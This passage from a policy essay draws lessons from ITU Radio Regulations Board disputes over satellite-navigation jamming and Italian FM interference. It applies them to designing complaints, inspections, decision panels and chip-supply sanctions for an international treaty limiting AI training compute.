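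The Board can't fine anyone or switch off a transmitter. It can cancel some entries in the Master Register, but that has no effect on a station that isn't registered. For example, ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 100th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025) notes that the Russian military stations that interfered with French and Swedish satellites were not in the register. Russia wouldn't give details of the stations because they were military. The Board replied that it could still consider interference from military stations.

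The remaining option is publicity. Since 2022 an administration has been able to ask the Board to publish information about a case of harmful interference. The Board rarely does so. It told Jordan in November 2024 that publication would be premature, and a year later it held back a web page about the French and Swedish satellites because the governments were talking. This is sensible, since a government has less reason to negotiate once the bad publicity has already happened.

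### Israel, Jordan and Egypt

Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so they are easy to disrupt. A jammer drowns them out, while a spoofer transmits false signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. In 2024 Jordan complained of interference from west of its borders. ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service (RNSS)* records that the interference affected aircraft navigation systems, radio stations used in humanitarian work, and telecommunications networks that need precise time.

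Israel offered to investigate, but by March 2025 it said it had found no source on its territory that matched the complaints. Egypt had also complained by then. On 10 July the Bureau convened separate meetings between Israel and each of its neighbours. Israel then promised to transmit only when there was an imminent and verifiable threat to human life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes.

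By November nobody had complained again, and the Board considered the cases resolved. The lack of complaints is good evidence that flights and ships were no longer having serious trouble, but it doesn't show that Israel kept to 15 minutes. Israel and Iran had also stopped fighting in late June, so Israel may have had less reason to jam.

### The Baltic region

Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania have had much less success with Russia. A letter in the files of TTJA, the Estonian regulator, *harmful interferences to gnss system* (2024), reports interference with satellite navigation in the Gulf of Finland. Russia had acknowledged the complaints but sent no substantive response. Another letter in TTJA's document register says aircraft near the Russian border were affected most. Estonia's monitoring and reports from its air navigation service pointed to sources in Russia's Leningrad region.

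In July 2025 the Board noted that Russia was causing the interference deliberately to protect its infrastructure. It said a military conflict between two countries couldn't justify endangering lives in others. By March 2026, according to ITU, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania reported that the interference happened every day and had spread to ground-level receivers and mobile phone networks. In some areas half of it was spoofing.

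At an online meeting on 12 March, Russia told Lithuania that the interference might come from military equipment protecting Russian nuclear power stations and other sites from threats that relied on satellite navigation. It invoked Article 48 of the ITU Constitution. Lithuania answered that the Constitution doesn't exempt military stations from the duty to prevent harmful interference. The Russian officials said another authority set the power and duration of the signals, and that discussions between ministries would take three to six months.

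Eleven governments, supported by 20 more, submitted a paper that month about interference to satellite navigation and satellite networks (ITU's *Submission from the Administrations of Estonia, Finland, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Moldova* (2026)). Lithuania complained to the Board again in time for its July meeting. The UN's aviation agency had already rebuked Russia in October 2025, but it has no real power to enforce its decisions either. RNT Foundation's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025) adds that Finland and Sweden were strengthening the fibre networks that distribute precise time, so they would depend less on satellites.

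Talks over communications satellites went slightly better. In January 2026 Luxembourg said the interference to its satellites had ended. France had received no reports of interference since March 2025, but that improvement began seven months before its October meeting with Russia, so the meeting can't explain it. Sweden set up a direct contact with the Russian authorities, who now acknowledge its complaints promptly, but there was still interference to one of its satellites on 20 March.

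### Italian radio stations

Italian FM stations have interfered with broadcasters in neighbouring countries for about 20 years. Croatia alone has sent about 11,700 interference reports, and France, Malta, Slovenia and Switzerland also complain. Italy has also begun using digital radio frequencies without coordinating them with its neighbours, though nobody has reported interference from those.

The Italian regulator has ordered stations to make changes, but some owners have successfully challenged its decisions in court by questioning where the interference measurements came from. Italy therefore planned to pay stations to return their licences voluntarily. The scheme was due to start by the end of 2025 with €20 million, though the Board thought it would probably need more money. By March 2026 Italy had abandoned the scheme and promised binding rules instead.

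Italy changed course after the European Commission opened an infringement procedure. According to RedTech, a radio trade publication, the Commission sent a formal notice in November 2025 and could eventually take Italy to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose financial penalties. Italy sent the Commission a detailed action plan. When the Bureau's Director wrote to Italy's foreign minister in January, the reply came from a department in another ministry.

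Even the threat of penalties hasn't yet improved reception. In July 2026 the Board found that there were new cases of interference and that Italy hadn't given it the details of the plan. France reported that Italy had suspended their bilateral talks because of the Commission's procedure. The Board reminded Italy that the procedure didn't release it from its ITU obligations, and blamed Italy's difficulties on its decision not to follow the 1984 plan for FM frequencies.

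### Why only one of these disputes ended

Israel could satisfy its neighbours and still jam signals in an emergency. Russia says it can't solve the problem until threats to its infrastructure end, so a 15-minute limit on jamming would defeat the purpose of the jamming. Italy has no such security reason, but its government would have to confront private broadcasters that have beaten the regulator in court.

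Better evidence would have made little difference in the Baltic region, because Russia no longer disputes where the signals come from. Better evidence might help Italy's regulator, and the Board has asked Italy to take measurements jointly with its neighbours so that both sides accept the results. In terms of the compliance condition above, detection was close to certain in both places, but the resulting loss was small.

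All three situations would arise under a compute agreement. Some governments would correct a breach once inspectors pointed it out, and some would struggle to control their own companies. A government that thought it needed a secret model for its security would probably behave like Russia.

### A complaint when nothing has been disturbed

A state complaining about compute would have to describe a breach instead of an injury. Its form could ask for:

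- the location of the site
- the rule that the host has allegedly broken
- an estimate of the number of H100-equivalents, with a range
- the source of each piece of evidence, in confidence if necessary
- the innocent explanations that the complainant has considered

Any member and the register's own staff should be able to file a complaint, because no particular country would be the victim of a violation. The staff would also have to check whether pieces of evidence were independent, since two newspaper reports that rely on the same smuggler amount to one piece of evidence.

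Suppose 1 in 100 buildings with an unusual power supply hides AI chips, and each independent piece of evidence is ten times as likely to turn up at a guilty site as at an innocent one. The odds start at 1 to 99 and grow tenfold with each piece:

| Pieces of evidence | Chance that the site is hiding chips | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | None |
| 1 | 9% | Ask the host for an explanation |
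| 2 | 50% | Inspect |
| 3 | 91% | Inspect, and stop the machines in the meantime |

These figures are illustrative, but they show why a single tip is a poor basis for punishing anyone. A refusal to admit inspectors is also weak evidence if innocent governments often refuse. If 90 per cent of guilty governments would refuse, and 30 per cent of innocent ones would do so to protect military secrets, a refusal would raise a 50 per cent probability of guilt only to 75 per cent. A treaty should therefore make refusal a breach in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest, without treating it as proof that the chips exist.

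The procedure would have to be much quicker than the Bureau's checks under No. 13.6, which allow months for a reply. A thousand H100s could finish a run of 10^24 operations in 29 days. They would also be easy to move, because the 125 eight-chip servers holding them would weigh about 130 kg each, or 16 tonnes in total, and one or two lorries could carry them.

A timetable could look like this:

| Time after the complaint | Step |
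|---|---|
| 2 days | The host acknowledges the complaint, and inspectors put cameras at the exits and a meter on the power supply |
| 5 days | The host explains the site or lets the inspectors in |
| 10 days | The inspectors report what they found |
| 30 days | A panel decides whether there was a breach |

Because a host's failure to reply would have consequences, the register's staff would need to confirm that the host had received the complaint. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Bureau's spam filter caught Armenia's objections to other countries' broadcasting plans and deleted them after seven days, although Armenia's email provider had sent delivery receipts. The Board accepted the objections as on time, but a lost message would do more harm to a government accused of hiding chips.

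### Answering without giving away secrets

An innocent host could often answer a complaint with electricity bills, equipment invoices and a short inspection. If the building belonged to a bank, inspectors could look for AI chips without seeing any customer data.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for inspecting sensitive sites would be useful in compute inspections. The host may cover equipment, remove documents and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. It may also log off its computers. That would be a mistake in a compute inspection, because a machine that is off draws little power and can't sign a message to prove which chips it contains. The host could instead turn off the screens and leave the machines running.

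For a military site, the inspectors could agree in advance to report only whether they had found more than 16 H100-equivalents, the threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Other governments would learn nothing else about the site and would have to trust the inspectors, so the team should include people from several countries, but probably nobody from the country that complained.

If inspectors did find unregistered chips, the host would have to show how they had been used. Because the host might have deleted the records, a treaty could presume that the chips had been running since their purchase. A thousand H100s running for a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty. This presumption would remove the incentive to delete records, but it would be harsh on a university that had bought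 chips openly and forgotten to register them. The host should be able to rebut it with job records, or with power bills showing that the chips had been mostly idle.

### Who should decide

The Board meets too seldom for this timetable. A compute register would need a panel that could meet within days. Its members should sit out cases that involve their own countries. The Board already does something similar. Its chair, Sahiba Hasanova, is from Azerbaijan, and in March 2026 the vice-chair presided over the discussion of Armenia's objections, which often concern Azerbaijan's stations.

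Countries could also use complaints to look inside a rival's data centres. To prevent similar abuse, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its 41-member Executive Council 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection it considers frivolous or abusive. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members (31) vote to stop it. This is a better rule for compute than requiring a majority to approve each inspection, since the United States or China could probably block approval by persuading enough friendly countries to abstain.

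The two countries with the most compute would both want a veto, and they might refuse to join without one. The least damaging compromise would be to let them veto penalties but not inspections or the publication of findings. Other governments could then still learn what inspectors had found and respond on their own. But penalties against either of the two countries would be rare, which would make it hard to justify punishing anyone else.

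### Cutting off chips or repairs

The most obvious penalty is to stop selling chips to the offender. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents and normally doubles its stock every year. A one-year ban would leave it with 100,000 instead of 200,000, which is a serious loss, but it could still use 32,000 of its existing chips to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. A supply ban would therefore be better at deterring violations than at stopping a run in progress.

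Cutting off a country's chip supply would also work best against countries with little power. Nobody could easily cut off the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. China has already lost access to many of them because of export controls, so it has less to fear from another ban. Offering to relax the controls in return might give China a stronger reason to comply.

Suppliers could also refuse to repair chips or replace broken ones. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, faults in the chips and their memory interrupted training roughly 200 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 8 per cent a year. At that rate, a country with 100,000 chips and no spare parts would still have 92,000 after one year and 78,000 after three. Many faults don't destroy the chip, so the number would probably fall more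 slowly. Withholding software updates might hurt sooner, though engineers can keep old software running for a long time.

Remote shutdown would be faster than either, if manufacturers built it into the chips. It would also be the easiest sanction to abuse, and the government with access to the switch might use it in an unrelated dispute. Other countries would then have good reason to buy chips elsewhere or build their own, which would weaken the register.

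Milder sanctions carry some of the same danger. The countries that could cut off supplies are home to companies that might gain if a competitor were punished. A ban on a whole country could also deprive hospitals and researchers of chips because of something its intelligence service did. Enforcing a rule can hurt people who had no part in making it, as the dispute over Starlink in Iran shows.

A treaty could reduce these risks by letting suppliers impose bans under it only after the panel has found a breach. Each ban should end automatically when inspectors confirm the breach is over, and small purchases for civilian use should be exempt. A government that repeatedly files baseless complaints could lose the right to complain for a year. Inspectors should stop the machines only on strong evidence, because a wrong decision would be expensive. If each chip earned $2 an hour, a three-day halt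 at a site with 100,000 chips would cost about $14 million.

The United States could still restrict chip exports for its own reasons, as it does now. The treaty could at most make it harder to present such restrictions as enforcement of a shared rule.

### What an owner loses with its register entry

Losing an entry can badly hurt a satellite operator. Viasat lost a satellite in August 2023, six months after launch. The company had planned for the satellite to resume use of frequencies that Britain had registered for the network INMARSAT-6-28W and suspended in December 2022. Britain had until 17 December 2025 to bring them back into use, but told the Bureau in November that it would miss the deadline. The Bureau removed the entry in January 2026.

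In March Britain asked for an extension to September 2027, when a replacement satellite would be ready. By then the Bureau had examined many other countries' requests without taking the network into account, and their operators might have made plans or investments on that basis. The Board declined to restore the entry. Britain could file again, but the new filing would have to fit around systems that had been behind the original one in the queue.

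Losing part of an entry can also harm a company. De Selding (2026) reported in November that the ITU had extended a deadline for Open Cosmos, a European company planning a broadband network, but had halved the company's constellation. He called the decision a setback.

Losing its entry in the register hurts a satellite operator because others plan around its satellites only while they are listed. A data centre doesn't need anyone to leave room for it, so its chips would run just as fast if the register's staff deleted its entry.

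States could attach benefits to an entry in the register so that losing it mattered more. Manufacturers could sell chips only to registered sites and repair them only there, and cloud companies could rent capacity only from those sites. A commercial operator would then have a lot to lose, but a government laboratory that already had its chips and served no outside customers would lose much less, at least until its hardware wore out.

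Registration could also protect data centres, as an entry in the Master Register protects against radio interference. The nearest equivalent for compute would be a promise by all members not to sabotage registered data centres or attack them over the internet. Owners in rival countries might value that promise, since a large training cluster is an expensive and vulnerable target. But states would have to agree that deleting an entry didn't permit attacks on the site, or a dispute over registration could lead to one.
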